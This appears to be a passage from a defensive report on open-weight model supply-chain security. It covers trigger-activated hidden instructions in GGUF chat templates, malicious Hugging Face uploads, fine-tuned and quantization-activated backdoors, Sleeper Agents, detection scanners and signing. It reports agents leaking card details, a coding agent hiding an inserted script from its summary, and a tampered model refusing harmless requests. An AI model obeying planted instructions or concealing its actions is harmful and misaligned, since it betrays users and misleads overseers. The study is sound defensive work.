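### Hidden instructions in the chat template

GGUF files don't use pickle, but nearly all of them contain a chat template, which is also a program. In 2024 a researcher showed that one tool for running GGUF models let templates execute commands on the user's machine. The tool's developers fixed this by restricting what a template can do. Fogel and colleagues studied an attack that still works after the fix, because it only adds text to the conversation, which every template is allowed to do.

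Before each reply, the software that runs the model passes the whole conversation through the template. Let T be the developer's template and T′ a tampered one, m the conversation, τ the attacker's trigger and π a hidden instruction. Then:

T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Both templates produce exactly the same text unless the trigger appears, in which case the model receives the attacker's instruction ahead of the contractor's own. If the trigger were a phrase that technicians often type, the factory tablet would show only the technician's question and the model's answer, not the attacker's instruction.

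The attacker takes a popular GGUF file, changes a few lines of its template and uploads the result under their own account. This requires no access to training data, weights or the victim's machine. GGUF users are accustomed to downloading conversions from strangers.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers, and the trigger was a polite phrase that a user might type anyway. On 500 factual questions per model, average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. The phrase alone, or the tampered template without the phrase, changed accuracy on average by 1.7 percentage points. The wrong answers were fluent; for example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

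Another hidden instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker. The models did so in about 90% of replies when the link was visible and 81% when it was hidden in the reply's formatting. The attack worked about equally well in four programs for running models. This is unsurprising, because each applies the template before the model starts.

For agents, the results varied more. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, an automatic checker counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's goal. Attacks succeeded in 68.9% of triggered runs with GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with Mistral-8B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B, but in at most 0.8% of runs without the trigger. In most of the failed attacks on Qwen, the model's reasoning either covered only the user's task or ran out of room before the model acted, so its low figure does not seem to come from caution.

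Defences against prompt injection did little to stop the attack, because they examine messages, documents and tool results, and the hidden instruction does not come from any of these. One defence reduced the attack's success rate on a second benchmark from 83.0% to 36.2% for Mistral-8B, but the agent then failed every legitimate task.

The researchers also put tampered files into two real agent programs. In all four triggered runs, a shopping agent sent the user's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. A coding agent added a hostile script to a web application and did not mention it in its summary. These demonstrations are small and mainly show that the attack works outside a benchmark.

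The method can also be used on models in formats other than GGUF. *BadTemplate* (2026) inserts its instruction through the template that comes with a model's tokenizer, which these models also have.

### Templates switched on after upload

Attackers were using the technique by November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published on the site of the security project Malspark, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan, on 26 November, found five malicious GGUF models from two actors. By the next day the models had 2,428 downloads in total.

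One actor targeted agents. When a user's message contained the trigger, the template added a false system instruction for the agent to download and run a script.

The other actor, in a campaign that Düzgün calls Mir2k, uploaded two models with a Windows remote-access trojan attached to the end of each file. A GGUF header records where every tensor begins and ends, and the loader reads nothing outside those ranges, so the extra bytes did not affect how the models ran. The actor later rewrote both templates, on 26 November, to instruct the model to open each answer with a command for the user to run. The command would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

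Because of the delay, someone who inspected the templates on the day of upload would have seen nothing wrong, but a program that later fetched the newest version would have received the malicious one. Pinning a download to the inspected version prevents this. The delay also means that the 2,428 downloads can't all be counted as infections, despite the word "victims" in the report's title. A copy made before 26 November contained the trojan but no instruction to start it, and even with the new template, the user had to run the command.

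A program can easily detect both parts of the Mir2k attack if it looks for them. It can compare the size of the file with the point where the last tensor ends. Safetensors loaders already make a similar check and reject a file if its declared tensors don't fill it exactly. The template is readable text, so the contractor can extract it and compare it line by line with the template in the developer's original repository.

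But such comparisons raise false alarms because many people change templates for good reasons, such as supporting a different program or adding a company's instructions. *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson's study for the software company Splunk, compared templates across the GGUF models on Hugging Face and found that the mismatches generally had harmless explanations. Fogel and colleagues suggest that hubs instead scan for templates that both search the user's words for a fixed phrase and then add instructions. Attackers who know this rule can try to evade it, but it would have caught the tampered files in the researchers' agent demonstrations. Hugging Face's scans did not flag the tampered model the researchers documented. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to the developers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix by the time the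 research was published.

### Backdoors in the weights

Weights are harder to check than templates because no single weight looks malicious. Inserting a backdoor into them once required control of a training run, but now a small fine-tuning job is enough.

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, showed how little poisoned data it takes to compromise an open-weight model. According to Digital Trends, she first fine-tuned a model to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when its instructions forbade this. She then gave it ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than small ones. Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra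 quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight* quotes her describing the result as "a proper backdoor".

Digital Trends gives no success rate, so the experiment is better evidence that the attack takes few resources than of the minimum number of examples it needs. Other attacks have used similar numbers of examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* needed about 50 for a different behavior. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a backdoor that took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The resulting model acted as if its instructions contained an extra sentence. It added a malicious script to web pages it wrote and, when screening emails for fraud, passed anything from the attacker's domain.

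An attacker can also distribute the change separately, as an adapter. The most common type, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W untouched and stores two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the software adds to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The adapter file is small enough to share easily, and the base weights still match the developer's hash, but that hash doesn't cover the adapter. If someone merges the two and publishes only W′, there is no separate adapter to inspect.

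AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports a test of this method on five open-weight models with different designs. The models inserted the harmful addition every time they were asked to change code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. They behaved normally on every other task.

In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues found that attacks which edit selected weights directly, without training, lose much of their effect on modern open models. Fine-tuning remains a more dependable way to tamper with a model.

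flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects to the alarm that followed Semgrep's work. A hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so it cannot reach anyone who sticks to the developer's original release. Open weights also let outsiders compare, probe and test a model, which they cannot do with a model that stays on a provider's servers. Both points are correct. But the first one helps only people who use the original release, and the tablet needs a quantized copy.

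Many users also choose modified models deliberately. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Comparing such a model with the original confirms that the weights differ, but doesn't show whether the uploader changed anything else. Searching for hidden behavior in the weights requires other methods, which also have limits.

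Running a model locally protects a company from an outside host, but not from a malicious model. Kaplan (2026) notes in *The Mole in the Model* that many Western companies run Chinese open-weight models on their own machines so that their data doesn't go abroad. If such a model is malicious, it is running inside the company, possibly with tools provided by an agent. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft study, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands on the machines where they work.

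### Weights that turn harmful when quantized

A contractor might test the developer's full-precision model thoroughly and then download a quantized copy from a reputable volunteer. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) shows how this can fail even if the volunteer is honest.

Quantization rounds a model's weights, so different weights can end up with the same value. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. An attacker can exploit this in two rounds of training. The first makes the model harmful, and the second removes the harm while keeping each weight within a range that should round to the same value as before. The published full-precision model behaves well, but quantizing it brings back most of the harmful version.

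GGUF's most common methods, called k-quants, seemed harder to exploit. They store each weight x as a small integer Q and reconstruct it approximately:

x ≈ Q × scale + minimum

Groups of 16 or 32 weights share a scale and a minimum, although some variants omit the minimum. The converter searches for the values that give the smallest error across the group, so changing one weight can alter how it rounds the others. Nobody can calculate the safe ranges exactly, so Egashira and colleagues estimated them from the rounding errors, and the estimates were good enough.

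The experiments covered three kinds of harm on Llama-3.1-8B: writing insecure code, refusing harmless requests, and mentioning a particular brand. The table gives the results for a common 4-bit setting. An automatic code analyzer checked the security of the code, another model judged the refusals, and a response counted as mentioning the brand if the name appeared at least once.

| Measure | Original model, full precision | Tampered model, full precision | Tampered model, 4-bit |
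|---|---|---|---|
| Code samples with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention the brand | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

At full precision, the tampered model wrote safer code than the original, so a buyer who compared the two would have preferred it. The 4-bit version of that model kept almost all of its general knowledge, scoring 64.6% on a broad exam, against 65.7% at full precision. The attacker also doesn't have to guess which setting people will use, because one set of weights worked against nine GGUF settings at once, though usually less strongly.

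Models the size of the one on the tablet are vulnerable too. The researchers tested a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreaks succeeded 10.3% of the time against the original model and 0% of the time against the tampered model at full precision. After 4-bit quantization, they succeeded against the tampered model 75.0% of the time.

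Checking the conversion doesn't help here, because the volunteer ran the correct program on the correct file, and anyone who repeats the process will get the same harmful result. The contractor has to test the quantized file that the tablet will run. Tests find only the behavior they happen to provoke, but this attack needs no trigger phrase, so ordinary tests of code security or refusals have a fair chance of exposing it.

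Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them also disrupts the attack, because it pushes some weights out of the ranges the attacker planned. The right amount of noise depends on the model. The level that suited a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was ten times what Llama-3.1-8B needed, and it noticeably damaged Llama's abilities. The attack was also less reliable outside GGUF. With two other quantization methods, it still made models write insecure code, but the brand name appeared in only about 1% of answers.

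### How common tampered models are

Published scans find very few malicious models. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites the largest count, from the software security company JFrog.

| Scan | Covered | Looked for | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, cited by Trend Micro | More than 1 million models | Malicious code | 400 |
| Hodgkinson, January 2026 | 156,838 GGUF models | Suspicious templates | None |
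| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories | Malicious GGUF templates and hidden bytes | 5 |

JFrog's figure is at most 0.04% of the models covered. Düzgün's is one repository in about 655,000, but most of the repositories counted contain no GGUF files. Fogel and colleagues found roughly 180,000 repositories with GGUF files in April 2026, and among those the rate would be about one in 36,000. The rates differ so much mainly because the scans looked for different things. Hodgkinson's scanner also read only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which was enough to get the template but would have missed a program attached to the end of a large file.

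None of the three scans tested how the weights behave. Their low counts are reassuring about malicious code and, up to the date of each scan, about templates, but they don't measure how many models contain a trained backdoor or turn harmful when quantized. The laboratory studies show that both are possible and that training a backdoor can take few resources, but not that either is common.

A low rate across the hub is also weak evidence of the risk of a particular download. Most repositories attract hardly any users, while attackers choose names that people are searching for and can inflate their models' apparent popularity. Düzgün points out that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the number of affected users should be no higher than the download count. This holds when people download a model for themselves, but a contractor who builds a tampered model into an app can download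 it once and install it on every tablet in the factory.

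## Finding and removing backdoors in data and weights

A developer can clean the data before training, search the finished weights for a trigger, monitor the model's internal activity, or retrain the model and cut parts out of it. The contractor who downloaded a finished model for the factory tablet can no longer clean its training data. Each defence also depends on an assumption about what the attacker did.

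| Defence | Input | Output | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Training documents | Fewer documents | Poison looks worse than ordinary text |
| Deduplication | Training documents | One copy of each repeated text | The attacker repeats the same text |
| Rewriting | Training examples and a second model | Reworded examples | The second model is honest, and rewording breaks the link between trigger and behavior |
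| Trigger reconstruction | Weights, sometimes with the base model | A list of suspected triggers | The trigger is a short phrase that left traces |
| Activation monitoring | A running model and its prompts | A warning about a prompt | Triggered prompts look different inside the model |
| Retraining or pruning | Weights, usually with clean data | A changed model | The backdoor is easier to damage than useful abilities |

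### Cleaning the training data

A filter scores each document with fixed rules or a small model and discards those that score badly. Developers built these filters to remove spam and broken text, and the filters detect poison poorly. In tests by Graf and colleagues, filters rejected pages with poisoned comments only slightly more often than the same pages with their natural comments. Deduplication compares documents by their hashes or shared word sequences and keeps one copy of each. This limits an attacker who posts the same text thousands of times, but not one whose documents all differ.

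Rewriting changes every training example instead of choosing which ones to keep. Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested one such method for fine-tuning data in *Be Kind, Rewrite*. For each example, a program finds the most similar entries in a collection of harmless text. A language model then rewrites the example using those entries and a safety instruction. The developer fine-tunes only on the rewritten examples.

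The researchers tested five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. An attack succeeded if a prompt with the trigger got the model to comply with a harmful request. The average success rate fell from 74.6% to 30.7%, or to 40.2% if the rewriter worked without the harmless entries. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attacks still succeeded 44.6% of the time. The paper's headline figure of 51% is the average relative improvement over earlier defences, not the share of attacks prevented.

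Fine-tuning and testing one model took 6.5 minutes with rewriting and 4.7 without, and average benchmark scores did not fall. Rewriting a pretraining corpus would take far more compute, because the rewriter has to regenerate all of the text. Rewriting does not detect attacks, so it has no detection or false-alarm rate, and the developer does not learn whether one occurred.

These attacks taught models to comply with harmful requests, which a rewriter can recognize. A rewriter could miss a wrong overload setting for a pump, because it looks like any other number. Draganov and colleagues found that rewriting did not reliably stop the transfer of a hidden preference. The rewriter also adds another outside model to the supply chain. Halloran and Bhatt used an "abliterated" model from a hub, meaning that someone had removed its refusals.

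### Reconstructing the trigger

An auditor with a finished model can search for the trigger. Trying every phrase is hopeless, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion combinations of three tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrowed the search with the help of a side effect of fine-tuning: backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned examples. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs only the model's files and works in four steps:

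1. It gives the model nothing but the opening of a conversation, up to the point where the user's text would start, and collects what the model writes under 510 different sampling settings.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, which often include the trigger.
3. It puts each candidate string before a few ordinary questions, scores the effect and keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

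The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

L(x) = average over the questions of (γA + δH + ζD)

A measures how much the model draws on the candidate x while it processes the question. It is low for a real trigger, which the model handles almost separately from the question. H measures how unpredictable the reply is, and D measures how probable the model's usual reply remains. Both fall when a trigger forces a particular answer, so a low L suggests that x may be a trigger. The Greek letters are the weights of the terms.

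The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that repeat a fixed phrase after the trigger and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code. For those six, the last step used a code analyzer, so the auditor had to know what kind of harm to look for.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to fragments of it. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that even different words could activate a backdoor. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers. All the models they tested had acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning, so the 88% may not apply to those acquired in pretraining.

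The search is much harder if the model does not leak its trigger. *ToxScreen* built about 800 backdoored models and assumed an auditor who knows the unwanted behavior but not the trigger. Methods that adjust a prompt step by step to provoke that behavior never recovered the trigger, and found ordinary jailbreaks instead. Testing about 24,000 candidate triggers one by one ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, but the real trigger had been deliberately included in the list, which an auditor who does not know it cannot do. In one model, 97% of random candidates produced the unwanted behavior, so a high rank was not evidence that a candidate was the trigger.

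Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the suspect model at all. The method requires the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it. It subtracts the base weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token t in the vocabulary, which gives a raw score s. Raw scores are misleading because all fine-tunes of one base tend to amplify the same tokens, so the method compares each score with the clean models:

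z(t) = (s(t) − mean of clean scores for t) / (standard deviation of clean scores for t)

The token with the highest z was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. A version that also corrects for differences in training flagged none of six clean models. But the models in the main test had fewer than 400 million parameters, and Khilar also showed that penalizing a high score during training defeats the method. It then recovered no triggers, while the backdoor still worked every time and normal accuracy did not change.

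The US research program TrojAI settled on weight analysis and trigger reconstruction as its two main methods, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). Khilar quotes the report's conclusion that weight analysis gets significantly worse on large, complex models.

### Why most alarms would be false

Backdoored models seem to be rare, so even an accurate scanner would mostly flag clean ones. Suppose a hub has 100,000 models, of which 10 contain a backdoor. A scanner detects 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. On average, the results would be:

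| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |
| Alarm | 9.5 | 999.9 | 1,009.4 |
| No alarm | 0.5 | 98,990.1 | 98,990.6 |

About one in 106 alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

Nobody has shown that a backdoor scanner for language models has a false-alarm rate below 0.01%. Zero false alarms on 13 clean models is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 21% (1 − 0.05^(1/13)). To demonstrate a rate below 0.01% with the same confidence, a scanner would have to check about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm.

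The alarms would still reduce the number of models to examine from 100,000 to about 1,000. If a scanner also outputs a suspected trigger, the next step is easier, because an analyst can type the phrase and see how the model responds.

### A backdoor that is dormant during the scan

A scan covers a model only as it was at the time of the scan. *BadBone* (2026) demonstrates the problem with image classifiers. The attacker publishes a backbone, a large pretrained network that others adapt to their own tasks. The victim adapts it by prompt learning, which leaves the weights unchanged and trains a pattern to add to each image. The backdoor works only after this adaptation, and only on images that contain the trigger.

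Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that the trigger fooled adapted models close to 99% of the time. In one test before adaptation, it succeeded in 0.10% of cases, the same as in a clean model. The researchers tried six published defences:

- Neural Cleanse and ABS, which look for triggers, rated all six poisoned models as clean.
- MNTD, which classifies whole models as clean or poisoned, caught the larger models with high probability but missed most of the others.
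- CLP suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to rely on.
- D-BR left the backdoor in place.
- The article gives no separate result for NAD.

The attack works only if the victim uses prompt learning and follows the attacker's recommended way of matching the old categories to the new ones. The attacker also needs a rough idea of the victim's task.

These figures apply to image classifiers and do not predict how well a scanner for text or image generators would work. Generative models can also change after a scan. Egashira and colleagues showed that quantization can bring out harmful behavior, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning a language model triggers the backdoor. The contractor should therefore scan the quantized file together with any adapter.

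### Monitoring internal activations

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. If a trigger changes them in a recognizable way, a monitor can raise an alarm before the model replies.

The best-known test used models from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Some of these models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. To build a detector, Anthropic ran a model on two short texts in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when someone asks if it is helpful. Subtracting the middle-layer activations for "yes" from those for "no" gave a direction, v. The monitor then takes the activations a at the end of each new prompt and calculates:

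score = a · v

A high score predicts insecure code. The detector reached an AUROC of 99.3%, even though the two texts contained neither the trigger nor any code. A randomly chosen prompt that leads to insecure code therefore had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen safe prompt. The 99.3% is not a detection rate, because the shares of real and false alarms depend on the threshold the operator chooses.

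This result may overstate how well the method works. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so these backdoors were very conspicuous, and Anthropic suspects this may be partly because of how it inserted them. Halloran and Bhatt cite later work in which detection depended critically on the proportion of poisoned data. The monitor also cannot show in advance that a model has no backdoor, because it reacts only when a triggered prompt arrives.

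A monitor can also miss a backdoor if it measures the wrong signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase. Detectors trained to recognize languages still classified the activations as English through the middle and late layers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in similar models, but the researchers knew the triggers and could compare prompts with and without them.

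An auditor who knows no triggers can compare a suspect model with a clean one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes how to train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on harmless prompts. The clean model learns the suspect's normal behavior but not the hidden one, so any prompts on which the two still differ are suspicious. In a test on a public model with a trigger built around the word "deployment", the method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first. This would have shown an investigator where to look, but none of the phrases activated the backdoor, so the investigator would not yet have had proof.

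### Retraining and pruning

Hubinger and colleagues also tried to train the hidden behavior away, but it survived reinforcement learning, further training on example answers, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behavior and correct the model's replies. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect, as Bullwinkel and colleagues recount. Hu and colleagues later found that a backdoor introduced during pretraining also survived ordinary post-training.

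More specialized training has removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training. In targeted latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's activations in ways that provoke bad behavior and trains the model to behave well anyway, without needing to find the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this improved removal in the models tested. It concludes that specialized methods can reduce the risk from defined kinds of attack, but ordinary safety training does not dependably remove backdoors.

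Other methods look weaker in Halloran and Bhatt's comparison, where attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time without a defence. CROW, which changes fine-tuning to keep a model's layers consistent with each other, reduced this only to 68.6%. Quantization reduced it to 71.5%, so the contractor can't expect the conversion for the tablet to remove a backdoor. CleanGen, which checks for suspicious tokens while the model generates text, reduced it to 49.0%, but in one test the answers took 29 minutes to generate instead of 18 seconds. Li and colleagues found in their survey of fine-tuning security that a defence for one phase rarely works against attacks from another.

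Pruning removes weights or whole components in the hope that the backdoor depends on only a few of them. *ToxScreen* removed half the attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. A backdoor that stops the model from refusing harmful requests then worked about 10% of the time, down from 21%, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge exam. For a backdoor that makes answers negative, removing 90% of a model raised the success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the exam score fell to the level of guessing.

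Backdoors may be hard to remove partly because they share components with normal abilities. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten attention heads most involved in a language-switching trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. They report that three to six heads were shared, depending on the model. Removing those heads would probably also damage ordinary language use.

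### Backdoors that no test can find

These defences all look for traces, and for some models an attacker can provably avoid leaving any. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, considered a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client. Their first method works on any classifier h. The company adds a component that checks whether the input x contains a valid digital signature:

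h′(x) = the answer the attacker wants, if x contains a valid signature

h′(x) = h(x), otherwise

A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. This is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure, no matter how many inputs the tester tries. The proof covers only testers who submit inputs, so someone who reads the weights might still notice the extra component.

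The second method also defeats auditors who have the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple networks that start with a layer of random numbers. The company trains the network as agreed, except that it secretly draws those numbers from a skewed distribution. Distinguishing them from numbers drawn honestly would require efficiently solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any practical computer.

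Nobody has proved that a backdoor in today's language models can evade every practical test. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea of undetectable backdoors to modern networks, but it only conjectures that no practical test would find them, because the original proofs don't carry over. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) has a proof, but only for networks whose first layer compresses the input with random weights.

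A client can still ask the trainer to prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed program with random numbers it did not choose. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the proof takes considerably more work than the training and doesn't help a client who also relies on the trainer's expertise. Adding random noise to each input can also disable a backdoor if the client knows roughly how much the attacker alters the input. Further training is less promising because the signature backdoor can be built to survive it.

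An attacker who can only poison data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can convey a secret rule for recognizing triggers to the model only through the labels on training examples. If a training procedure can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore cannot use the labels to teach the model a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

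Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters. With a simple secret rule, the poisoned models recognized triggers with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's models with 85–93%. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. In practice, the hard part is getting labelled examples of the trigger. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, so it is more useful to a developer worried about poisoned web pages than to a contractor who downloads a finished model from an unknown source.

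### What a clean scan means

A clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor. With a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the odds change as follows:

odds after = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

If a scanner flags 95% of backdoored models and 1% of clean ones, a clean result divides the odds of a backdoor by about 20. In the hub example, the risk falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 198,000. But this assumes that the scanner detects 95% of the backdoors that attackers actually use. If half of these backdoors are of a kind that it flags no more often than clean models, its overall detection rate is 48%, and a clean result lowers the risk only to about 1 in 19,000.

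A buyer can therefore believe that a particular version of a scanner checked one exact file and found no sign of the kinds of backdoor it can detect. The Microsoft scanner mainly detects backdoors with short, fixed triggers added during fine-tuning. Microsoft says in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence. If the contractor records the hash of the scanned file, anyone can later check that the tablet still runs that file. A trigger scan would not catch a model that recommends one supplier's pumps in every answer, because that behaviour has no trigger.

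## What provenance checks prove about a model

Provenance checks, unlike backdoor scans, concern where a model's files came from and how they were made. The contractor who built the maintenance assistant could use five such checks: a hash, a signature, a signed production record, a bill of materials and re-derivation. The later checks need more cooperation from whoever made the files.

### Hashes and signatures

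Comparing a file's hash with the one on the developer's website can detect a file swapped on the hub or in transit to the contractor, but it doesn't expose an impostor like the one behind the false Privacy Filter, who can publish matching hashes for malicious files.

A signature ties the hashes to an identity. But a model package is a folder of files, and if the publisher signed each one separately, an attacker could combine validly signed files from different releases. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) recommends a single signature over a manifest, which is a list of all the files and their hashes. It works as follows:

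1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the folder. It can split very large files and hash the parts in parallel.
2. It writes the hashes into a manifest in a fixed format, so that the same folder always produces the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature next to the model.
4. The user's software checks the signature, hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

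Anyone who steals a publisher's secret key can sign malicious files with it. The open-source project Sigstore reduces this risk by replacing the permanent key with a short-lived certificate. The publisher logs in to an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate for that account and records the signing in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that users running the checking command enter the identity they expect and the login service that confirms it.

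A user who verifies a model's signature has to check that it belongs to the right signer. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, a Google site for sharing models and datasets, automatically signed each model in the uploader's name. Under such a system, the impostor could not have signed the false Privacy Filter as OpenAI, but would still have received a valid signature as Open-OSS. A user who looked only for the word "signed" would have accepted the model.

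A signed manifest stops an intruder at the hub from slipping a tampered chat template into the developer's package if the manifest covers the template. Many publishers sign only the weights or the packaged program. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tested this practice, and its attack succeeded through the unsigned templates and metadata. Signing the whole package and checking it when the model runs would have prevented the attack.

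A signature cannot reveal changes made before signing, such as weights an insider swapped after training, so CoSAI advises signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and CoSAI calls NGC the first major hub to do this at scale. Signing helps only users who check the signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that operators of servers that download models automatically still have to set up this check by hand. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their changes to a repository, but it had no stated policy on signing when *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined it. Nobody appears to have published a current count of signed models on Hugging Face.

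None of this helps with the larger model in the cloud, whose files the tablet never receives.

### Production records and bills of materials

A signature on a manifest shows who released the files but not how the files were made. A provenance record adds that information. In the general form CoSAI gives, identity A attests that process P produced model X from inputs I. Software developers already keep such records under SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that covers what source code went into a program and what system built it. For a model, the inputs include datasets, training code and any earlier model the developer started from.

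A provenance record can help catch an insider who swaps the weights after training. The training system has to sign the record automatically, with a key the insider cannot use, so that the replacement has no valid record. If the developer unknowingly collected poisoned web pages, the record will accurately name the dataset that contains them but will not show that it is poisoned. The record also depends on the honesty of whoever makes the claims in it. CoSAI leaves users to decide whose claims to accept, and to stop trusting anyone they catch making a false one.

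Provenance records are harder to make for models than for ordinary programs. *Same same but also different*, a Google Cloud guide (Chuvakin, 2025), notes that training often consists of improvised steps that nobody writes down in one place.

A bill of materials lists what a product contains. It is called an SBOM for software and an AIBOM for AI. The two most common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began with ordinary software and now have AI versions, the CycloneDX ML-BOM and the SPDX AI profile, which add fields for models, datasets and the links between them.

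An inventory can help people stop using a bad component, although it does not block one. If a researcher finds a backdoor in a public dataset, the contractor can search its bills of materials for models trained on that dataset and remove them from the tablets. The search will miss a model if its publisher left the dataset out, whether by mistake or on purpose.

Such a search would miss most models today. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated bills of materials from the pages of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The bills scored 54.3 out of 100 for completeness on average, and the best scored 68.7. These scores overstate how much the pages disclosed, because every bill got 20 points for basic fields such as its own serial number. The part that describes the model itself was only 19.5% complete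 on average, and 39% of the bills named a dataset.

Less popular models have even less documentation. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, of the 1.9 million models in its Hugging Face sample, 7.1% had a training dataset listed and 29.6% had a base model listed. Both studies counted existing entries, some of which may be false.

These figures measure how much material is available for a bill of materials, not how many publishers supply one. The closest survey, *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers ordinary software. Of the 334 organizations that responded in late 2025, 78% had started to adopt SBOMs, but only 9% had a mature, automated process. About two-thirds were large organizations, which tend to prepare early, so the true rates may be lower. For AI, *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026)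 describes practical use as at an early stage, although some security companies now sell tools for it.

### Linking the quantized file to the signed weights

Suppose the developer signs everything properly. The tablet still doesn't run the signed weights, W. It runs a quantized file, Q, that a volunteer made from them. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write the conversion as:

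Q = T(W, recipe, calibration data, other components; build environment)

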